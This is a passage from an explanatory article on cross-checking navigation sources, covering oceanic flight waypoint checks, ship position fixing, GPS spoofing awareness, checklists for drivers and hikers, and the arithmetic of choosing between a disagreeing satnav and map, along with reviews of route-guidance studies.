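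The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out such checks in its advisory circular on oceanic operations, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does so in its North Atlantic manual, NAT Doc 007. Airlines adapt the details, but a typical sequence is:

1. One pilot loads the route into the flight computer. Another pilot then reads each waypoint's full coordinates from the computer and compares them with the flight plan and the clearance from air traffic control.
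2. The pilots compare the course and distance of each leg in the computer with those in the flight plan. If both have misread a digit, the leg will usually have the wrong length or direction.
3. Before leaving the coverage of ground-based radio beacons, they compare the aircraft's displayed position with a position from the beacons.
4. Shortly before each waypoint, they check the coordinates of the next one against the current clearance. After passing it, they check that the aircraft has turned onto the expected course.
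5. About ten minutes later, they plot the aircraft's position on a chart and compare it with the cleared route.

The second pilot has to read the coordinates from the computer itself, because the first pilot's notes would not show a typing error. The full coordinates matter because the short on-screen labels for two waypoints half a degree apart can look almost the same.

NAT Doc 007 also describes a way to mark these checks on the flight plan. One pilot writes a number beside each waypoint after loading it, and a second pilot circles the number after checking the coordinates. A tick shows that they have checked the course and distance, and a line through the number shows that the aircraft has passed the waypoint. A number without a circle shows that the second pilot's coordinate check is missing.

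The ten-minute wait gives an error time to become visible. Suppose an aircraft is cleared from 50° north, 30° west to 50° north, 40° west, but the computer contains 51° north for the second point. The leg is about 386 nautical miles long, and the wrong point is 60 miles north of the right one. At 480 knots, the aircraft covers 80 miles in ten minutes, by which time it has strayed by about

60 × 80 ÷ 386 = 12 nautical miles

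On a chart at 1:5,000,000, the error when the pilots plot their position would be between 4 and 5 millimetres, which they can see if they plot carefully. A minute after the waypoint, the error would be about a mile, or less than half a millimetre on the chart. If the pilots waited until the next waypoint to check, nearly 40 minutes after the plot, the aircraft would be 60 miles off its route.

The plot tests whether the aircraft is on its cleared route. Because it uses GPS coordinates, it cannot test whether the GPS position is correct. In the example, the GPS position is correct, and comparing it with the clearance, which is the independent source, shows that the aircraft is 12 miles north of where it should be. Only the comparison with the beacons in step 3 could reveal a spoofed position, and only if the spoofing has begun by then.

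The best-known failure to compare positions on an oceanic flight happened in 1983, before GPS was available. Korean Air Lines flight 007 left Anchorage for Seoul and gradually strayed into Soviet airspace, where a fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. ICAO's second investigation, in 1993, concluded that the autopilot had held a constant magnetic heading instead of following the planned route, and that the crew had not noticed for more than five hours. The aircraft's inertial navigation units calculated its position from its movements. If the crew had plotted one of those positions after an early oceanic waypoint, they would have seen that they were north of their track.

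### On a ship's bridge

The STCW Code, the international standard for watchkeeping, requires officers in coastal waters to fix the ship's position frequently, and by more than one method whenever circumstances allow. They must also positively identify all relevant navigation marks. The chief officer of the Royal Majesty did not do this when he accepted a radar echo as the buoy he expected.

The International Maritime Organization's guidelines on voyage planning recommend that the plan state how often the crew will fix the ship's position, give a main and a secondary method for doing so, and mark the areas where accuracy is critical. A plan that lists GPS as the main method and a second GPS receiver as the secondary one meets the wording but gives little protection against spoofing.

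How often an officer should fix the ship's position depends on how quickly the ship could reach danger. Suppose a ship is making 12 knots, or a mile every five minutes, and there is a shoal 2 miles to one side of its track. If it turned straight towards the shoal just after a fix, it would arrive in ten minutes. Fixes every ten minutes might therefore reveal the mistake too late, while fixes every five minutes would leave a mile in which to react. In the open ocean, where the nearest danger may be 100 miles away, an hourly fix is ample.

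To take a radar fix, the officer measures the distance and bearing of a fixed, easily identified object, such as a headland, and draws them on the chart from that object back to the ship. The distance comes from the radar echo and does not depend on GPS. The officer should not use the latitude and longitude that many radars show for the cursor, because the radar usually calculates them from the GPS position.

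Visual bearings work similarly. A bearing of a lighthouse gives one line on the chart, a bearing of a church gives another, and the ship is where they cross. A third bearing checks the other two, because if a landmark has been misidentified, the three lines usually won't meet near one point. The bearings need to come from a compass that doesn't rely on satellites, because spoofing can disturb a satellite compass too, as it did on the Maj. Richard Winters.

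Near land, officers can also use parallel indexing, a continuous check that requires no plotting. Suppose the planned track passes 2 miles south of a headland. The officer draws a line on the radar screen parallel to the track and 2 miles from the centre, on the headland's side. If the ship stays on track, the headland's echo moves along the line. If the echo moves off the line, the ship is drifting towards or away from the land.

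Depth is a cheap second check, but the officer has to allow for the ship's draught and the tide:

charted depth = depth under the keel + draught − height of tide

With 16 metres under the keel, a draught of 7 metres and 2 metres of tide, the charted depth should be about 21 metres. If the chart shows 60 metres at the GPS position, something is wrong. Over a flat seabed, however, the depth can match the chart for miles in every direction, so a match there is only weak evidence that the position is right.

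The plan should also state how large a difference requires action. If careful radar fixes normally agree with GPS to within a tenth of a mile, for example, a master could order officers to repeat any fix that differs by three tenths or more, and to call him if the second one does too. Officers will learn to ignore a limit that is too tight, as they would with an automatic discrepancy alarm. Writing the limit down in advance makes it harder for a tired officer to explain away a half-mile difference.

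### Where somebody may be jamming or spoofing

In March 2025 ICAO, the International Maritime Organization and the International Telecommunication Union issued a joint statement expressing concern about interference with satellite navigation. They asked governments to keep enough conventional navigation equipment to support aircraft and ships when satellite signals fail or are misleading. This equipment includes ground-based radio beacons. Many countries have been reducing their number to save money, which leaves crews with fewer beacons to check GPS against.

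Since 2022, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has advised airlines that crews near areas affected by interference should verify their position with conventional navigation aids. Signs of interference include a clock that jumps, a ground speed inconsistent with the airspeed and wind, or a ground-proximity warning at cruising altitude. In June 2025, EASA and the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, published a plan that included keeping a minimum network of conventional aids.

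Over water, an airliner's inertial units may be the only source of position besides GPS. They use no outside signals, but their error grows with time. If a unit may drift by 2 nautical miles an hour, a 5-mile difference from GPS after three hours is within the expected error, but a 30-mile difference needs an explanation. Pilots need the unit's own position for this comparison because many flight computers blend inertial and GPS positions into one, and spoofing can make the blended position wrong.

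Timing matters as much as equipment. An officer approaching an area with known interference should compare GPS with a radar or visual fix before entering, while both are probably right, and start dead reckoning from that confirmed position. This is much easier than searching three hours of GPS positions afterwards for the last good one.

Crews can use official warnings to decide when to check more often, but warnings can't cover every incident. A crew that compares sources only in areas on a published list will miss the first day of interference anywhere else.

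### Advice for drivers and hikers

Park rangers and mountain rescuers similarly advise the public, in simpler terms, to carry more than one means of finding the way and to check often that they are still on the route. The US National Park Service lists a map and compass as well as GPS among its essentials for hikers. Death Valley National Park warns visitors that satnavs have sent people to wrong places and closed roads, and tells them to carry maps to verify the directions.

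This advice is sensible, but much less evidence supports it than its authority suggests. Rangers see the people who got into trouble but seldom hear from those who noticed a wrong turn and went back. None of the experiments described so far taught drivers or hikers a checking routine and then gave them wrong directions to see whether it helped. In the closest experiments, students monitored gauges or spacecraft systems.

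"Check often" also leaves people to decide when, which is easiest to forget when everything seems fine. A short list made before departure can settle that. For a 240 km drive to a mountain trailhead, it might look like this:

| When | What to compare | What counts as a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Before leaving | The satnav's whole route with the destination on a paper map, found through its region and nearest town | A different region, a direction that makes no sense, or a distance more than a quarter longer than expected |
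| Before leaving | The last 30 km with a detailed map and the park's road information | An unsurfaced, closed or seasonal road that the driver did not expect |
| At five towns or major junctions, about 40 km apart | The name on the road sign with the next name on the list | The wrong name, or no sign of the place 15 minutes after it was due |
| Whenever the satnav changes the route | The new route with the map, after stopping | A route that misses the next place on the list, or leaves main roads without a clear reason |
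| At the start of the last road | The road and any warning signs with the map | A surface, gate or sign that does not fit |

The limits in the right-hand column are judgements, and a driver who knows the area could loosen them. Choosing the places takes perhaps ten minutes. Reading a sign takes a second or two, and a passenger can make the comparison. If checkpoints are 40 km apart, a driver travelling at 80 km/h who takes a wrong turn just after one should find out within about 45 minutes, including the 15-minute allowance.

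The driver should use the paper map, rather than the satnav's directions, to list the places along the route. If the satnav has the wrong town, a list made from its directions will contain the places on the way to that town, and every road sign will match the list.

On a walk, path junctions, streams and ridges can replace the towns. Hikers can use Naismith's rule to estimate when they should reach each one. It allows an hour for every 5 km and another hour for every 600 metres of climbing, so a junction 4 km away and 300 metres higher should take 48 + 30 = 78 minutes to reach. If it has not appeared after 100 minutes, the hikers may be slow, but they should stop and look at the map. The list should also include a time to turn back, which might have helped the party on Mount Shasta.

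When something doesn't match, the first step is to stop somewhere safe. The driver or hiker can then find the last confirmed checkpoint on the map and note the time and distance since then, which narrows down where the mistake happened. For instance, a hiker who left a known bridge 20 minutes ago is probably within 2 km of it. They can then look for something that depends on neither the device nor the list, such as another road sign, the direction of a river or a call to the ranger station.

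## When the two sources disagree, which should be followed?

A driver who stops after a mismatch may have no third source nearby, and then has to choose between the satnav and the map. With the invented error rates used earlier, the map is more likely to be wrong, even though the mismatch may look like a satnav error. The satnav was wrong on 1% of decisions and the map on 5%, and they disagreed on 59,450 decisions in a million.

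| What happened | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Satnav right, map wrong | 49,500 |
| Satnav wrong, map right | 9,500 |
| Both wrong, in different ways | 450 |

The satnav is wrong in 9,950 of these cases, or about 17%. A driver who followed the map after every mismatch would correct 9,500 errors but reject 49,500 good directions, about five for each error corrected. Comparing the two sources is pointless if he decides in advance which one to follow. Always following the map would leave him wrong on 50,000 decisions, the same number as if he had no satnav, and always following the satnav would leave him wrong on 10,000, the same number as if he had no map.

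The mismatch is still useful because it raises the chance that the satnav is wrong from 1% to 17%, which can make it worth looking for a third source. Suppose a wrong turn adds 20 minutes to the trip, and a two-minute stop is enough to find out whether the satnav is right. The stop avoids an average of 12 seconds of delay for a driver who hasn't compared the satnav with anything, but a little over three minutes for one who has found a mismatch.

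### Old maps, familiar streets and road signs

The 17% depends mostly on how often the second source is wrong. Ignoring the rare cases in which both are wrong, the calculation is roughly

chance that the satnav is wrong = 1% ÷ (1% + 99% × error rate of the second source)

| Second source | How often it is wrong (invented) | Chance that the satnav is wrong when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Old map in an area with many new roads | 20% | 5% |
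| Paper map in the example | 5% | 17% |
| Driver's knowledge of a familiar area | 1% | 50% |
| Road sign | 0.1% | 91% |

A driver should usually believe a No Entry sign over the satnav, and the satnav over an old atlas that lacks a bypass. But the same atlas may be wrong about where a town is even less often than a No Entry sign is wrong about access.

The satnav's error rate also varies. If it gives bad directions 10% of the time on desert tracks, and the map is wrong 5% of the time, the satnav is wrong in about 69% of their disagreements there.

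A third source can help even if it isn't very reliable. Suppose the satnav and the map name different towns, and a passenger who is wrong one time in ten agrees with the map. The map is then right about 94% of the time, because a mistaken passenger would seldom pick the same wrong town. At a fork with two branches, the figure falls to 63%, because a mistaken passenger has to agree with one of the sources. A road sign at the fork that agreed with the map would raise it to over 99%.

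### When a mistake could be fatal

Even a source that is probably right may not be the one to follow, because the two possible mistakes can have very different costs. The cautious option is better when

chance that the satnav is wrong × loss from following it > chance that it is right × cost of caution

If the satnav has a 17% chance of being wrong, a detour is worth taking when following the satnav's mistake would waste more than five times as much time as the detour adds. A driver could accept a ten-minute detour to avoid a wrong turn that would waste an hour, but not one that would waste half an hour. If the satnav's road might leave the car stuck in sand for two days, the detour is worth taking even when the satnav is very probably right.

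Sometimes one choice is safe whichever source is right. The captain of USS Guardian had two charts that disagreed about a reef, and he chose the one he thought more reliable. He could have planned a track that cleared the reef on both charts. Moving the midpoint of a 100-mile leg 10 miles to one side adds about 2 miles, or ten minutes at 12 knots.

If a mistake would be small and easy to undo, it can be reasonable to follow the satnav to the next road sign and use the sign as a third source. This works badly if the next place to turn round is 30 km away or the road is one-way.

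On an expressway in southern Poland, the two mistakes had especially unequal consequences. Interia's *Absurd na S1. Kierowcy jadą pod prąd bo słuchają nawigacji* reports that drivers turned round in front of the tunnels on a new stretch of the S1 and drove against the traffic four times in less than nine months after it opened. Staff of the national roads agency found that a navigation app could suggest a U-turn on the expressway to a driver who missed an exit, then suggest another near the tunnels if the driver ignored the first. The app was Google Maps, according to Polsat News' *Groźne manewry i jazda po prąd. Drogowcy znaleźli winnego chaosu na S1* (2026). Neither article quotes any of the four drivers, so the app is a likely but unproven cause.

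The agency advised carrying on to the next junction and turning round there, since a few extra minutes matter far less than the consequences of driving the wrong way. This holds even for someone who trusts the app almost completely. Suppose a driver is 99% sure that the U-turn is safe, and that if it isn't, one such turn in 50 ends in a fatal crash. Turning then carries a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing somebody, to save a few minutes. Stopping on an expressway to study a map is dangerous too, so the cautious option is not always to stop.

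*More than two wrong-way driving incidents recorded daily on English motorways* (Musa, 2026) reports 922 incidents in 2025, up from 811 in 2022 but down from 977 in 2024. An illegal turn, a wrong direction of travel or a failure to obey a sign or signal contributed to 1,272 fatal or serious collisions in 2025. These figures don't show how many of the drivers were following a satnav.

When a navigation system conflicts with road signs, the law usually requires drivers to follow the signs. A driver in Croatia told a court in Crikvenica that he had been following his app's instructions. The court rejected this defence because drivers must obey the signs and adapt to the road whatever the navigation shows, according to Večernji list's *Vozač u Karlovcu koristio navigaciju i dobio kaznu od 130 eura*. A court in Split ruled similarly against a speeding driver who said that his device had displayed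 the wrong limit.

The AA tells drivers, "If the road looks wrong, don't take it." Drivers who follow this advice will sometimes avoid a good lane, but that usually delays them by only a few minutes, and the hazards the AA warns about include fords and railway lines.

Drivers can also have a reason to decline a route when the satnav has made no mistake. Lancefield reported a survey for the road safety charity IAM RoadSmart in which 54% of drivers said that congestion on major roads had led to their being diverted onto rural ones. The charity asks drivers to consider whether saving a few minutes is worth taking a single-track road. Based on the shares of traffic and deaths Lancefield gives, there were about 1.8 times as many deaths per mile driven on rural roads as on all other roads combined. The risk on any one trip is small, so saving half an hour might justify the diversion where saving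 three minutes would not. A satnav that selects routes only by travel time does not account for this risk, so the driver has to weigh it against the time saved.

### A road sign against a satnav

In *Effect of multiple traffic information sources on route choice*, Imants, Theeuwes and colleagues (2021) tested what drivers do when two sources conflict. They put 24 experienced drivers, with an average age of 59, in a simulator and asked them to imagine driving to work. Each short drive ended at a junction where the driver could stay on the normal route or switch to another. An electronic sign above the road showed the expected travel time for each route, while a satnav told the driver to continue or divert. On some drives, the sign showed that the other route was quicker but the satnav said to continue.

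Most drivers relied on the sign, although the researchers had expected them to favour the satnav. Drivers were about as likely to switch routes when the satnav contradicted the sign as when it agreed. They also reported about the same trust in the source they had mainly used whether or not the two sources agreed, although the researchers had expected conflict to reduce trust in the information. The satnav mattered mostly when the sign showed equal times for both routes.

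These drivers seem to have preferred one source and used the other to break ties. A fixed rule like this makes comparing the sources pointless, although it may have been sensible here. Two travel times give a driver more to judge by than the word "continue", and the drivers may have had good experience with such signs.

The drivers never found out how long their chosen route had taken, so they couldn't learn which source was better, and the experiment can't show whether they chose well. They also had no third source to consult. A wrong choice would only have added imaginary minutes to their trip, and people might treat a conflict differently if one of the routes could be dangerous.

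### When people know how reliable the guide is

In the ambulance experiment by Kennedy and colleagues, it made no significant difference whether students heard that their navigation aid was 75% or 95% reliable, although drivers who weighed up a disagreement as in the calculation above should be readier to overrule a satnav they know to be unreliable. Thirteen of the 41 students ran out of time in the drive with the 75% figure and eight in the drive with the 95% figure, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

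This study is weak evidence about checking because the students had learned the route beforehand. The aid also departed from that route at the same point in both drives, whatever reliability the researchers had stated, so by the second drive the students had their own experience from the first.

If a student's memory of the route were wrong only 1% of the time, then by the same arithmetic, when the aid disagreed with it, the aid would be wrong in 97% of cases at a reliability of 75%, and in 84% of cases at 95%. The student should follow memory either way, so even someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would have shown no effect of the stated reliability. If memory were wrong 10% of the time, the figures would be 77% and 34%, and the stated reliability should have changed the choice. A better test would use a route that people only half know, and record whether they noticed the conflict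 and which source they followed.

If the students did give up on the aid sooner in the second drive, as Kennedy and colleagues believe, they would have stopped listening to its correct directions too. That did little harm on a route they had learned, but it could leave a driver lost in a strange city.

### Rejecting good directions

Bonsall and Joint (1991), in *Driver Compliance with Route Guidance Advice*, questioned drivers who took part in an early trial of route guidance in Berlin. The drivers often ignored the advice on regular journeys, where they had a low opinion of the recommended routes, but used it much more in unfamiliar areas.

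The two researchers also analysed decisions in a route guidance simulator, where they could measure how good each piece of advice was. People accepted good advice more often than bad. They were also influenced by outside evidence, such as whether the route headed towards the destination and what other drivers were doing. So drivers do some cross-checking without being told to. The behaviour of other drivers is a weaker check today, since all the cars turning into a lane may be following the same app.

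In *Driver acceptance of unreliable traffic information in familiar and unfamiliar settings*, Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz describe a US simulator experiment that varied the accuracy of traffic reports and measured what drivers lost by ignoring good information. The fullest account is in the Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998). The 48 participants all knew Seattle, and each made two simulated trips there and two in an invented "New City". The two road networks had the same structure, so any difference in behavior between the cities should have come from the drivers' knowledge of Seattle.

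Before each trip, the drivers marked their preferred route on a paper map. Each trip had seven stretches, and the drivers had to ask the system about congestion on each one before driving it. They began with a $15 bonus and lost part of it for every slower stretch they chose, and half of what remained each time they ran into heavy traffic. The system's information was entirely accurate for the first two trips. For the last two, it was wrong on two of the seven stretches for half of the drivers (71% accurate) and on four of the seven for the rest (43% accurate).

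With accurate information, the drivers lost an average of $10.34 in Seattle and $8.67 in New City. The amount of information they asked for did not differ significantly between the two cities, so they probably lost the extra $1.67 because they used it less well in Seattle. The researchers suggest that people in a familiar city relied more on their own idea of where the traffic would be. Their local experience was a poor second source for this, because someone who has driven in Seattle for five years knows the roads but can't know where today's jam is.

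Inaccurate information made the drivers ask more questions, an average of 34.8 per trip compared with 27.3. This was sensible, but they could only ask the same unreliable system. Their trust fell after a wrong report and rose again after correct ones, though not always fully. They kept using information that was 71% accurate, but when accuracy was 43%, they came to rate their confidence in themselves above their trust in the system.

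The accurate trips always came first, so the experiment did not show what happens when a bad system improves. The error rates of 29% and 57% were also far higher than a modern satnav's, and the errors were about traffic rather than roads. Road errors can be more serious, since a driver sent over a bridge that doesn't exist may lose the car, while a false report of a jam wastes only a few minutes.

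### Does ignoring the satnav pay off?

In the RAC's 2026 survey of UK drivers, 89% of satnav users said they sometimes ignored the satnav's directions, TaxiPoint reported. Of those, 84% said that doing so had turned out well, but this figure is weak evidence that drivers choose better than their satnavs.

The main difficulty is that drivers find out how long only one of the routes takes. A driver who leaves the motorway and arrives in 40 minutes doesn't know whether staying on it would have taken 35 or 55. If the back roads were clear, the trip will feel like a success either way, because moving feels quicker than queuing.

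It is also unclear how often the gamble had to pay off for a driver to say that it did. TaxiPoint does not give the wording of the question. Suppose each driver had ignored the satnav five times and gained time on only 30% of those occasions. The chance of at least one success in five tries is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

So if one success was enough for a "yes", about 83% of drivers could truthfully have given that answer even though ignoring the satnav usually made them later. People may also remember their successful shortcuts better than the ones that delayed them.

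Even if the drivers judged every trip correctly, they chose when to ignore the satnav, presumably when they could see a queue ahead or knew that a school was about to close for the day. Their success on those trips is weak evidence of how they would do if they ignored it in a town they had never visited. The survey also seems to have covered quicker routes rather than safer ones.

Some older evidence suggests that people are worse at choosing routes than they think. Before satnavs were common, an AA spokesman told Commercial Fleet that drivers added an unnecessary 12% to their journey times even on familiar ground, and up to 40% on unfamiliar ground. He said the figures came from British and American research, but the magazine gives few details, so they deserve caution.

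The drivers in the survey may still have been right to ignore their satnavs. Some surely knew about a closed road or a bad junction that the software had missed. A driver could check whether ignoring the satnav saves time by writing down its predicted arrival time before leaving its route, then counting how often they arrive later than predicted as well as earlier.
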